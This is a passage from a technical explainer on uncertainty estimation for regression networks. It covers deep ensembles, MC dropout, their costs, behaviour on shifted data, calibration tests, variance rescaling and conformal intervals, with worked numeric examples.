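$$s^2=\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_2-1)s_2^2+\frac{n_1n_2}{n}(a_1-a_2)^2}{n-1}$$

Suppose 10 passes have a mean of 5.0 and a variance of 0.09, and 40 more have a mean of 5.1 and a variance of 0.12. The variance of all 50 passes is then 0.114.

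There are two other ways to reduce the running time of MC dropout. If dropout acts only in the later layers, the earlier layers can run once and only the rest need repeating, as Postels and colleagues did with their image-segmentation network. Passes can also run in parallel if the hardware has enough capacity.

The numbers below are based on the formulas and measurements above, and on some judgement about how much error each use can tolerate. Memory and time figures are for the depth network, which takes 56 megabytes per member and 3.5 milliseconds per pass. Training computation grows in proportion to the number of members.

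| Use | Members | Memory for the members | Dropout passes | Time for the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean | 5 | 280 MB | one ordinary pass, or more than 100 random ones | 3.5 ms, or more than 0.35 s |
| Standard deviation that is mostly noise | 5 | 280 MB | 20 | 0.07 s |
| Standard deviation that is mostly spread | 10 with the t factor, or 50 if affordable | 0.56 GB or 2.8 GB | 50 to 100 | 0.18 to 0.35 s |
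| Ranking inputs by spread | 5 to 10 | 280 to 560 MB | 50 | 0.18 s |
| Probability of a 1% event, by counting | rarely practical | – | 1,000 for a rough value, 10,000 for a 10% error | 3.5 to 35 s |

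## What changes compared with a single network

Five networks or 50 dropout passes take more computation than one network run once. They produce a somewhat different prediction and add a standard deviation that can vary from input to input. The effect on the prediction is easier to analyse, because a short identity gives the exact change in squared error.

### Why averaging reduces the squared error

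Take one input with target y. Each member's error is the error of the average minus the member's own distance from the average:

$$y-\mu_m=(y-\mu_*)-(\mu_m-\mu_*)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-\mu_m)^2=(y-\mu_*)^2-2(y-\mu_*)\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The middle term is zero, because the members' distances from their own average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

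$$(y-\mu_*)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-\mu_m)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The squared error of the average is therefore the members' average squared error minus the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result for neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for a weighted average if the weights sum to one and the average squared error and the spread use the same weights.

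In the running example, the members predict 10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 9.9 and 10.1. For a target of 10.6, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.64, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.31. By the identity, the squared error of the ensemble mean is this average minus the variance of the predictions, or 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25.

The spread is never negative, so the average always does at least as well as the typical member, but it may not beat the best one. Here members 1 and 3 were closer to the target than the average, but nobody could have picked them in advance. For a target of 9.7, members 2 and 4 would have been closer.

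One member can also be more accurate than the average over the whole data set. Suppose five members make independent errors that average zero, with a variance of 1 for one member and 9 for each of the other four. The average has an error variance of (1 + 4 × 9)/25 = 1.48, which is higher than the best member's 1. The members of a deep ensemble share one design, so this seldom matters unless a training run fails. Krogh and Vedelsby kept only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks had converged. They also note that the best weight for a member can be zero if it predicts badly or its predictions are too similar to those of the others.

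The guaranteed gain applies to squared error. All five predictions lie below the target of 10.6, so their average has an absolute error of 0.5, the same as the members' average absolute error. Averaging reduces absolute error below the members' average only when their predictions fall on both sides of the target.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) warns that people often wrongly cite the identity as the reason all ensembles work. With squared error, the identity requires the ensemble to take the arithmetic mean of its members' predictions. If the target is 500, the two networks from the earlier example, which predict 100 and 400, have an average squared error of 85,000. Their arithmetic mean, 250, has a squared error of 62,500, but averaging the logarithms of their predictions and converting back gives 200, whose squared error of 90,000 is worse than the members'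 average.

Computing the spread does not require the target. The members' average squared error equals the spread plus the squared error of their mean prediction, so it is at least as large as the spread. A large spread therefore means that the members have a large average squared error, although their mean prediction may still be correct. Their average squared error can also be large when the spread is small, because the members may all make similar errors.

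Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread of an ensemble's predictions for active learning. They trained five small networks on a square wave, starting from a single example. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest spread to the training set. The ensemble's error fell significantly faster than with randomly chosen examples, and the results varied less between runs. The square wave had no noise, which made this a favourable case for the method.

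### How large the gain is in practice

According to the identity, averaging multiplies the members' root mean squared error by

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{\text{average spread}}{\text{members' average squared error}}}$$

In the running example this is 0.90, a reduction of 10%. If the spread is 2% of the squared error, the reduction is 1%. Noise in the targets adds to the squared error but not to the spread, so the relative reduction is small on noisy data.

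In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of 20 networks on 7,350 measurements. The networks predict the heat flow at which the film of liquid on a heated surface dries out, which can damage the fuel in a nuclear reactor. The ensemble had a root mean squared relative error of 3.02%, and the standard deviation between members averaged 1.54% of the prediction. The identity then implies that a typical member had an error of about 3.4% or more, so averaging reduced the error by roughly 10%.

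Gains on other data can be too small to detect. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* tests BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and each scale the shared weights by a few factors of their own. BatchEnsemble and a deep ensemble tied for the lowest RMSE on California housing prices, and all the methods tied on a diabetes data set.

In the 2017 benchmark, an ensemble of five mean-variance networks had a slightly higher RMSE than a single network on several data sets. Averaging cannot cause this, because an ensemble's RMSE never exceeds the average RMSE of its members. The single networks must have had a lower RMSE than the ensemble members had on average, either by chance or because they were trained differently.

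The identity also applies to dropout passes, but it guarantees less because it compares their average with a typical random pass, not with an ordinary pass that uses every unit.

### Two examples of extrapolation

Far from the training data, averaging may barely improve the prediction, and the standard deviation matters more. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 readings of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then ran them on dates well past the end of those readings. They had centred the readings, so an output of 0 meant the average concentration in the data. With dropout switched off, a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units predicted 0 for a distant date. The concentration had been rising for decades, so a return to the old average was absurd, but nothing in the network's single output showed that it was unreliable.

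With dropout left on, the same network predicted a similarly wrong mean, but with a wide uncertainty band around it. A Gaussian process behaved similarly. None of the models continued the seasonal cycle.

The band kept widening with distance from the data when the network used ReLU units, but its width stayed bounded with tanh units. Gal and Ghahramani drew the tanh band at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see. The width is bounded because a tanh unit's output always lies between −1 and 1, so its contribution to the prediction cannot be larger than its weight. For 100 such units with weights of 0.1 and a drop probability of 0.1, the formula for dropout in the last hidden layer gives a standard deviation of at most 0.33.

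The comparison is a plot, with no count of how many later readings fell inside the band. A wide band is a useful warning here, but its width depends partly on whether the network uses ReLU or tanh. The band may not widen at all inside gaps in the data, as explained in the section on dropout.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a simpler curve, y = x³, with 20 training points and noise with a standard deviation of 3. They compared uncertainty estimates from the spread of five networks trained with squared error, the predicted standard deviation of one mean-variance network, and an ensemble of five mean-variance networks. Learning the noise variance gave better estimates than using the spread alone. The ensemble improved on the single mean-variance network, especially farther from the training points, where a single network gives no measure of how much fitted functions differ.

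Such an ensemble can still fall short. For example, suppose the training inputs end at x = 4, where the curve has a height of 64 and a slope of 48. ReLU networks eventually continue in straight lines, so suppose also that five networks give the same prediction at x = 4 and continue from there with slopes of 40, 44, 48, 52 and 56.

At x = 6, the five networks predict 144, 152, 160, 168 and 176. Their mean is 160 and the standard deviation between them is 11.3, or 11.7 with the noise included. The true value is 216, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. A single mean-variance network might have given a standard deviation of 3, so the ensemble is a large improvement. But all five networks continue in straight lines where the true curve bends upwards, so they all predict too low.

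### One larger network instead of several small ones

A fairer comparison gives the single network the same resources as the ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues did this with image classifiers, training four copies of ResNet-18 and one network with wider layers, WideResNet-18-4. Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

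The ensemble and the larger network both scored 0.084 on familiar photographs and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Abe and colleagues also measured how much each improved over a single ResNet-18 on every photograph. The two tended to improve on the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements on the familiar set and about 0.77 on the new one.

They then found that members disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs, mostly because each member's own probabilities were less decisive there. Among photographs with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement differed between familiar and unfamiliar ones by only a few percentage points, or by an amount chance could explain. In a small example, exact Bayesian inference did give a higher variance for unfamiliar inputs in the same kind of comparison. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in using ensembles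 to separate ignorance from noise.

They also compared hundreds of single classifiers and ensembles on familiar and shifted images. A single network's score on familiar images largely predicted its score on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same relationship. Ensembles did better on shifted images, but no better than would be expected of a single network with the same score on familiar images.

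The result on accuracy should carry over to regression fairly well. The Brier score is a squared error, so the same identity gives the gain from averaging, and it does not rule out a larger network reducing the error just as much. The size required will depend on the data. Abe and colleagues note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network.

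The result on uncertainty applies less well to regression. A single classifier can indicate uncertainty by dividing its probability among several classes. A regression network trained with squared error has no such output, and the noise variance predicted by a mean-variance network need not grow for unfamiliar inputs. A larger network might price the lighthouse more accurately, but its output still wouldn't show that the price was uncertain.

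Someone who needs only an accurate predictive mean should therefore try a larger network before training an ensemble. An ensemble is easier to justify when the goal is to warn about unfamiliar inputs, although the warning may be too weak.

### Regression tests on shifted data

Most benchmarks split their data at random, so the test inputs resemble the training inputs. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets with three kinds of split, including a random split and a soft shift, in which the test cases were skewed towards one end of a physical variable's range but still overlapped with the training data.

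The third was a hard shift. In five data sets, the training and test data did not overlap. For example, the test concrete was older than any training specimen, and the test ships moved faster than any in the training data. In the other two, the test data covered a new fault in jet engines and an air-quality sensor's continued use from autumn into winter.

Under the hard shift, the 95% intervals from the 11 methods that always return one contained on average only 40% to 75% of the targets, depending on the method. If the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero, the predicted standard deviations would have to be about 1.7 to 3.7 times as large to reach 95% coverage. A test found no systematic differences in the methods' ranks (p = 0.63), but seven data sets are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

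Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly but gave standard deviations that were too small. Such an ensemble can still show which predictions most need checking, but its intervals are too narrow to use as stated. Tuning on data from the training conditions does not reliably fix them. Improvements on validation data from those conditions predicted improvements under the soft shift but not under the hard shift, where the rank correlation was 0.04.

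High coverage alone is not a good result either. Some Gaussian process intervals contained every target only because they were twice as wide as the whole range of targets. Across the study, coverage fell most where the point predictions became less accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025) report a result more favourable to ensembles in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*. They corrupted the inputs of the Protein data in five ways, such as adding noise or setting random values to zero, and measured the average gap between stated and actual coverage over a range of intervals. The deep ensemble's gap stayed near 11 percentage points as the corruption grew, while the gaps of two kinds of deep Gaussian process increased. However, one of the two started at 2.6 points and still had the smallest gap at most levels of corruption.

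The ensemble's stability may come from a poor fit. If a network makes little use of its inputs, corrupting them has little effect on its predictions or calibration. The ensemble's average absolute error on uncorrupted data was 5.53, compared with 3.43 and 4.02 for the Gaussian processes. The 2017 deep ensembles had an RMSE of 4.71 on the same data set. RMSE is never lower than average absolute error, so the newer ensemble, with an RMSE of at least 5.53, was less accurate.

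Furlong and colleagues tested a shortage of data instead of a shift by repeating their training with only nine measurements and keeping the same test set. The table shows the average relative error and the average standard deviation across the 20 networks. In the hybrid versions, an established engineering formula makes the first estimate and the networks predict only a correction to it.

| Model | Error, 7,350 points | Standard deviation, 7,350 points | Error, 9 points | Standard deviation, 9 points |
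|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks alone | 1.9% | 1.5% | 35.4% | 23.5% |
| Hybrid with the Biasi formula | 1.8% | 1.3% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Hybrid with the Bowring formula | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 2.7% |

For the networks alone, the standard deviation rose about 15-fold while the error rose about 18-fold, so the standard deviation gave a clear warning. Adding the Biasi formula made the predictions much more accurate, but the standard deviation gave a much weaker warning, rising by only about half while the error more than tripled. All 20 networks in a hybrid start from the same formula, so their spread does not reflect any error in the formula that they fail to correct.

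### Training, memory and time

An ensemble multiplies all three requirements by M. MC dropout multiplies only the computation for each prediction, by a factor of T. The table uses the depth-estimation network from the previous section, which needs 56 megabytes of memory and about 3.5 milliseconds per run.

| Cost | One network | Five networks | One dropout network, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
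| Memory | 56 MB | 280 MB | 56 MB |
| Time per prediction, runs in sequence | 3.5 ms | 17.5 ms | 175 ms |
| Time per prediction, all runs in parallel | 3.5 ms | about 3.5 ms | about 3.5 ms |

Running the passes in parallel saves time, but 50 passes still take 50 times the computation of one. A noise output adds almost no time or computation.

The extra training often adds less to the total work than it appears from the table, because the modeller can search for good settings once and use them for every member. If a modeller tries 40 configurations and then trains the final model, a single network takes 41 training runs and an ensemble of five takes 45, about 10% more. Furlong and colleagues tried 1,000 configurations before training their 20 networks, using a procedure that saves computation on the poor ones.

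Gal and Ghahramani found that dropout networks also took longer to converge. Training on the Naval data took 95 seconds with the best settings already known, and 276 seconds including the search for them.

An ensemble can need less total computation than MC dropout if it makes enough predictions. Suppose training one network takes 10 hours on the same hardware that makes the predictions. Training five networks instead of one adds 40 hours, but each prediction takes 157.5 milliseconds less than it would with 50 MC dropout passes. The ensemble therefore uses less computation after about 914,000 predictions. A camera that processes 30 images a second would reach that number in under nine hours.

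A larger network can use as much memory as an ensemble. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between those layers, so the wider network uses about as much memory as four of the original ones. When memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training one simpler network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions.

### When one network with a constant variance is enough

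The simplest alternative is a single network with the same standard deviation for every input, estimated from held-out errors. This gives error bars of about the right size on average for new inputs of the same kind. On the 2017 power plant data, it would have come close to the ensemble's NLL.

A constant is less suitable when the size of the errors varies between inputs. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, average zero and have a variance σ²(x) that depends on the input. Using the average variance everywhere, instead of the correct variance for each input, raises the expected NLL by

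$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x)]-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma^2(x)]\right)$$

If half the houses have a standard deviation of 18 and half have 22, the loss is 0.01, which few users would notice. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the loss is 0.11, and with 10 and 30 it is 0.26. A mean-variance network can avoid much of this loss without an ensemble if it learns the noise variance well.

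Adding the spread between predictions to the estimated noise variance may make the intervals less accurate on inputs that resemble the training data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, all the models estimated similar noise variances on such test data, but the deep ensemble, BatchEnsemble and MC dropout also added a spread, which gave them higher calibration errors.

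One network with a constant variance is therefore enough when new inputs come from the same source as the training data, the noise is similar everywhere, and the user needs only a prediction and an estimate of its typical error. It is a poor choice for active learning or selective prediction, because a constant variance can't be used to rank which inputs to measure or check first. It also can't show when an input is unfamiliar.

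A simple range check can catch some of these. If the oldest concrete specimen in the training data is 90 days old, a program can flag any prediction for one-year-old concrete without running a second network. The check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a one-room flat with the floor area of a mansion.

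## Testing and rescaling the standard deviation

A standard deviation predicts how large the errors will be, so it can be checked against the actual errors on held-out examples, which must not be used to train the networks or choose their settings. Each example has a predictive mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a true target y. Several tests use the scaled error, (y − μ)/σ.

### Four kinds of test

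The simplest test measures coverage at several levels:

1. Calculate intervals for each level. For a Gaussian, the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals extend 0.67σ, 1.28σ and 1.96σ on either side of the mean.
2. Count the share of targets inside each set of intervals.
3. Compare the shares with the stated levels.

If coverage is too low at every level, the standard deviations are too small. If the 50% intervals contain too many targets and the 95% intervals too few, the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and no single rescaling factor can correct both. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) summarizes the difference between expected and observed coverage as a miscalibration area, which is zero when the two agree at every level.

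A forecast can pass this test even if it doesn't depend on the input. If house prices are Gaussian, predicting the mean and standard deviation of all prices for every house produces correct coverage at every level.

A second test compares stated and observed errors in bins. Sort the examples by σ and split them into bins of equal size. In each bin b, calculate the root of the average stated variance, RMV, and the root mean squared error, RMSE. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) averages the relative difference over B bins:

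$$\mathrm{ENCE}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\left|\mathrm{RMV}_b-\mathrm{RMSE}_b\right|}{\mathrm{RMV}_b}$$

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, while *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) compares variances instead of their square roots. A bin with a stated standard deviation of 10 and an RMSE of 20 contributes 1 to the first version and 3 to the second, so values from different papers may not be comparable. With 100 examples per bin, even a perfectly calibrated forecast scores about 0.06 on the first version, because each bin's RMSE has sampling error. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that outliers can distort the ENCE.

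A third test checks whether larger standard deviations go with larger errors. One curve plots the average error of the remaining predictions as predictions are removed in order from largest σ to smallest. A second curve plots the same average when they are removed from largest actual error to smallest. The area between the curves, known as AUSE, is zero for a perfect ranking. Spearman's rank correlation between σ and the absolute error is a common alternative.

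The average NLL and CRPS evaluate the mean and standard deviation together. They are useful for comparing forecasts of the same targets, but a single value does not show whether a standard deviation is too large or too small.

### Good ranking and good scale

Suppose two ensembles make the same predictions for four houses but state different standard deviations, in thousands of dollars.

| House | Absolute error | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
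|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 23 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 23 |

Ensemble A's standard deviations rank the errors perfectly, but every error is four times its standard deviation, so all four prices fall outside their 95% intervals. Ensemble B's standard deviations have the right overall scale, since the RMSE is 23, but they cannot rank the houses by error.

The average NLL is 10.1 for A and 4.6 for B. Multiplying A's standard deviations by 4 lowers its NLL to 4.0, below B's, but no single factor can make B's standard deviations rank the houses. A is therefore better for choosing which houses to inspect, even before rescaling, while B gives better error bars until A is rescaled.

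### What comparisons of the tests found

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared four measures on artificial data and preferred a coverage-based calibration error, which needed the fewest test examples to give stable results. One of their data sets shows how a ranking test can mislead. Each target lay near one of two curves, chosen at random, and the ensemble predicted the midpoint with a wide standard deviation. The midpoint was equally far from both curves, so the standard deviation could closely match the size of the error. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.007, against 0.518 for the true distribution. But its Gaussian put much of its probability between the curves, where almost no targets lay, and its NLL was 0.81, against −0.79 for the true distribution.

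The paper advises against using Spearman's correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error, because it was close to zero even for the true distribution. Those values look wrong. In the data with varying noise, the noise standard deviation was proportional to |cos(1.5πx)|, so its rank correlation with the absolute error should be about 0.5 if the inputs are evenly spread, but the paper reports 0.03. The correlation would not reach 1 even for a perfect forecast, because some predictions with a large standard deviation happen to be nearly right.

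Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 measures on 26 data sets, using ensembles of five networks. On the 16 real data sets, they also applied four recalibration methods, which adjust the stated uncertainty to match held-out errors. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved while another got worse. Almost any recalibration can therefore look successful if a paper reports only a measure that improved.

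They then introduced errors into forecasts that were correct by construction. Multiplying every standard deviation by 0.9 usually changed the NLL and CRPS by less than 3%, their threshold for counting a change. The next table, calculated for Gaussian errors with the correct mean, shows why.

| Stated ÷ true standard deviation | Coverage of 95% intervals | ENCE | Increase in NLL | Increase in CRPS |
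|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.81 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 4.0 | 10.4 | 24% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.5 | 0.32 | 16% |

The NLL and CRPS are both nearly flat around the correct standard deviation, so a 10% error barely changes either score. Halving the standard deviation raises the NLL more than doubling it does, but raises the CRPS less. A percentage change in the NLL has no fixed meaning, because changing the units of the target adds a constant to it.

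In the most realistic of Wibbeke and colleagues' tests, the mean and the standard deviation were too large for some inputs and too small for others. Measures based on coverage often improved with these errors, probably because opposite errors cancel in an average over all inputs. The ENCE detected the errors more reliably, and Wibbeke and colleagues recommend it, with at least 500 to 1,000 test examples and about 100 per bin. A forecast that doesn't depend on its input can also have a low ENCE, so it makes sense to report CRPS or the NLL alongside the ENCE.

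### How a small ensemble distorts the tests

The binned and ranking tests treat σ as exact, but the spread of five members is a noisy estimate. Suppose the five members and the target are independent draws from the same Gaussian, with the same variance for every input, so the ensemble is as reliable as five members can be. In the tenth of cases with the smallest spread, the RMSE is still about 2.7 times the stated standard deviation, and in the tenth with the largest spread it is about 0.7 times. This happens because sorting by spread puts the cases where σ is too small by chance in the first bin and those where it is too large in the last.

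The same effect flattens a straight line fitted to squared error against spread. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, calculate the slope to expect. Let v be the variance over all possible members for an input, s² the spread of M members with divisor M − 1, and ε = s² − v the sampling error. They multiply each squared error by M/(M + 1), to remove the sampling error of the ensemble mean. For a reliable ensemble, the slope is then

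$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(s^2)}$$

where the variances run over the test inputs. With infinitely many members, ε is zero and the slope is 1.

For example, let v be 50 for half the inputs and 150 for the rest, so that Var(v) is 2,500. With five Gaussian members, Var(ε) is the average of 2v²/4, which is 6,250, and the expected slope is 0.29. With 50 members, the expected slope is 0.83. A slope of 1 from five members would mean that the squared error rises about 3.5 times as fast as v, even though the result would look ideal.

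In practice v is unknown, so Spaeth and Roberts estimate Var(ε) from the members alone, by averaging this quantity over the inputs:

$$\frac{M}{(M-2)(M-3)}\,m_4-\frac{M^2-3}{M(M-2)(M-3)}\,s^4$$

Here m₄ is the average fourth power of the members' distances from their mean. The formula needs at least four members but no targets. It changes the slope used for comparison and leaves the forecasts unchanged.

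They tested the correction on ECMWF temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead. When they used one ensemble member as the true temperature, the predicted and measured slopes had a correlation above 0.99 across the map. With real temperatures, the slope differed significantly from the prediction over about 15% of the area, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Most of the flattening therefore came from the small number of ensemble members.

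### One factor for every standard deviation

The simplest repair multiplies every standard deviation by one factor, α, the root mean square of the scaled errors on N held-out examples:

$$\alpha^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n-\mu_n)^2}{\sigma_n^2}$$

This value minimises the NLL on those examples. For ensemble A it is 4. If the errors are Gaussian, the factor is about 5 when 80% intervals contain only 20% of the targets, as in the 2017 song data.

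Multiplying every standard deviation by the factor α leaves their ranking unchanged, and α is sensitive to outliers. If 99 scaled errors have size 1 and one has size 30, α is 3.2, which makes the intervals for nearly all the predictions much too wide.

Rescaling by a single factor also cannot replace a missing noise variance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and the standard deviation across the members' predictions is 1 for half of the inputs and 5 for the other half. If this spread correctly measures the rest of the error, the total standard deviations should be 10.0 and 11.2. Fitting one factor to the spread alone gives 7.3 and 36.4. The noise variance should therefore be added before any rescaling.

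*Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (2025) replaces σ with aσᵇ, fitting two numbers, a and b, instead of one. A power b below 1 brings the largest and smallest standard deviations closer together, which could offset some of the exaggerated differences in a small ensemble's spread.

### The correction for small committees

Researchers who simulate atoms often call an ensemble a committee and use its spread as the whole variance. With few members, α is then too large even if the spread is right on average. Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling*, trace this to the inflated average of 1/s² and the sampling error of the committee's mean. For Gaussian members, removing both effects gives

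$$\alpha^2=-\frac{1}{M}+\frac{M-3}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n-\mu_n)^2}{s_n^2}$$

If five members have an average squared scaled error of 8.4, the plain formula gives a factor of 2.9 and the corrected formula gives 2.0. With four members and a true factor of 1, the plain formula gives about 1.9. In a test on water, the corrected factor from four members was within 10% of its value for a large committee. Imbalzano and colleagues recommend at least six members where possible if later calculations combine the predictions non-linearly.

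The plain factor can still be the better choice for intervals from the same small committee. For five reliable Gaussian members it is 1.55, which widens the usual 1.96s to 3.04s, almost exactly the Student-t interval. The 95% intervals then have the right coverage, although the 68% intervals contain about 77% of the targets. With the corrected factor of 1, the nominal 95% intervals contain only 85% of the targets. The corrected factor is better for measuring how far the spread understates the error, or for rescaling a larger committee of the same kind.

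### Rescaling after pooling

If the modeller rescales each mean-variance network's variance to match that network's own errors and then combines the networks, the combined variance will be too large. This happens because averaging the networks' predictions lowers the squared error by the spread of those predictions, while the mixture formula adds that spread to the variance.

Pooling first avoids this problem, because α then compares the combined variance with the errors of the combined mean. Schäfer and colleagues and Imbalzano and colleagues both calculate the factor this way. They then move each member's prediction away from or towards the ensemble mean:

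$$\mu_m \leftarrow \mu_*+\alpha\,(\mu_m-\mu_*)$$

With α = 2, predictions of 10.2, 9.8, 10.5, 9.9 and 10.1 become 10.3, 9.5, 10.9, 9.7 and 10.1. The mean stays at 10.1 and the standard deviation doubles. A program can then run a further calculation on each adjusted prediction and use the spread of the results as the error bar.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction replaces the Gaussian multiplier, such as 1.96, with one taken from held-out errors. The version that uses the ensemble's standard deviation works as follows:

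1. Train the ensemble and make no further changes to it.
2. On n separate calibration examples, compute the absolute scaled errors |y − μ|/σ and sort them.
3. For 95% intervals, take the k-th smallest as q, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the interval from μ − qσ to μ + qσ.

With 99 calibration examples, k is 95. If the 95th smallest scaled error is 3.4, a house with a predicted mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 20 gets an interval from 232 to 368. With fewer than 19 examples, k exceeds n, and the only interval with guaranteed 95% coverage is infinitely wide.

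The proof uses the rank of the new example's scaled error. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, then the new scaled error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scaled errors are sorted. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95%, or slightly more if there are ties.

The errors need not be Gaussian, and σ need not be calibrated. Doubling every σ would halve q and leave the intervals unchanged, so fitting α first is unnecessary. If σ ranks the errors badly, the intervals are still valid, but wider than necessary for some inputs and too narrow for others.

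The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples. For one set of 99 calibration examples, the true coverage typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. With 999 examples, the typical difference is 0.7 points.

In *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training and conformal uncertainty quantification*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ensembles of 20 networks that predict the solutions of physical equations on a grid. With 300 calibration solutions for each of four problems, the 95% intervals contained between 94.7% and 95.5% of the test values. They pooled all the grid points, so the 95% guarantee applies to the average over points and solutions, not to any particular point or to whether a whole solution stays inside its band.

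### Shifted data and particular kinds of input

When new data come from a different source, they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. If errors are Gaussian and double relative to σ, 95% intervals contain only about 67% of the targets. Adding more calibration data from the old source does not correct this undercoverage.

Tolloso and colleagues measured the effect of such a change on ensembles of ten mean-variance networks that predict molecular energies. They trained on the lower-energy half of each molecule's arrangements and tested on higher-energy ones. The ranking of errors improved, and the standard deviations could still be used to identify the worst predictions, as in the engineering tests with shifted data. But the ENCE rose about fourfold, or sevenfold for networks first trained on more plentiful, less accurate energies. A flexible recalibration curve fitted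 to the lower-energy data did not correct this increase. A conformal multiplier, though a different method, has the same weakness because it is also computed from the old errors.

Even without any shift, intervals with correct average coverage can contain too few targets for particular kinds of input, and a small ensemble is enough to cause this. In the earlier example of five reliable Gaussian members, suppose the true variance is the same for every input and the calibration set is large. The conformal intervals then contain 95% of all targets, but only about 72% in the tenth of cases where the members happen to agree most closely. Where they disagree most, coverage is almost 100%. A user who acts only on the predictions with the smallest standard deviations would therefore find the target outside the interval far more often than the stated 5% of the time.

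Calibrating each group separately, such as each type of building or range of σ, restores the guarantee for that group if the modeller defines the groups in advance. Each group needs at least 19 calibration examples for a 95% interval, and preferably several hundred, so the method can't be used for types of building that have rarely been sold.
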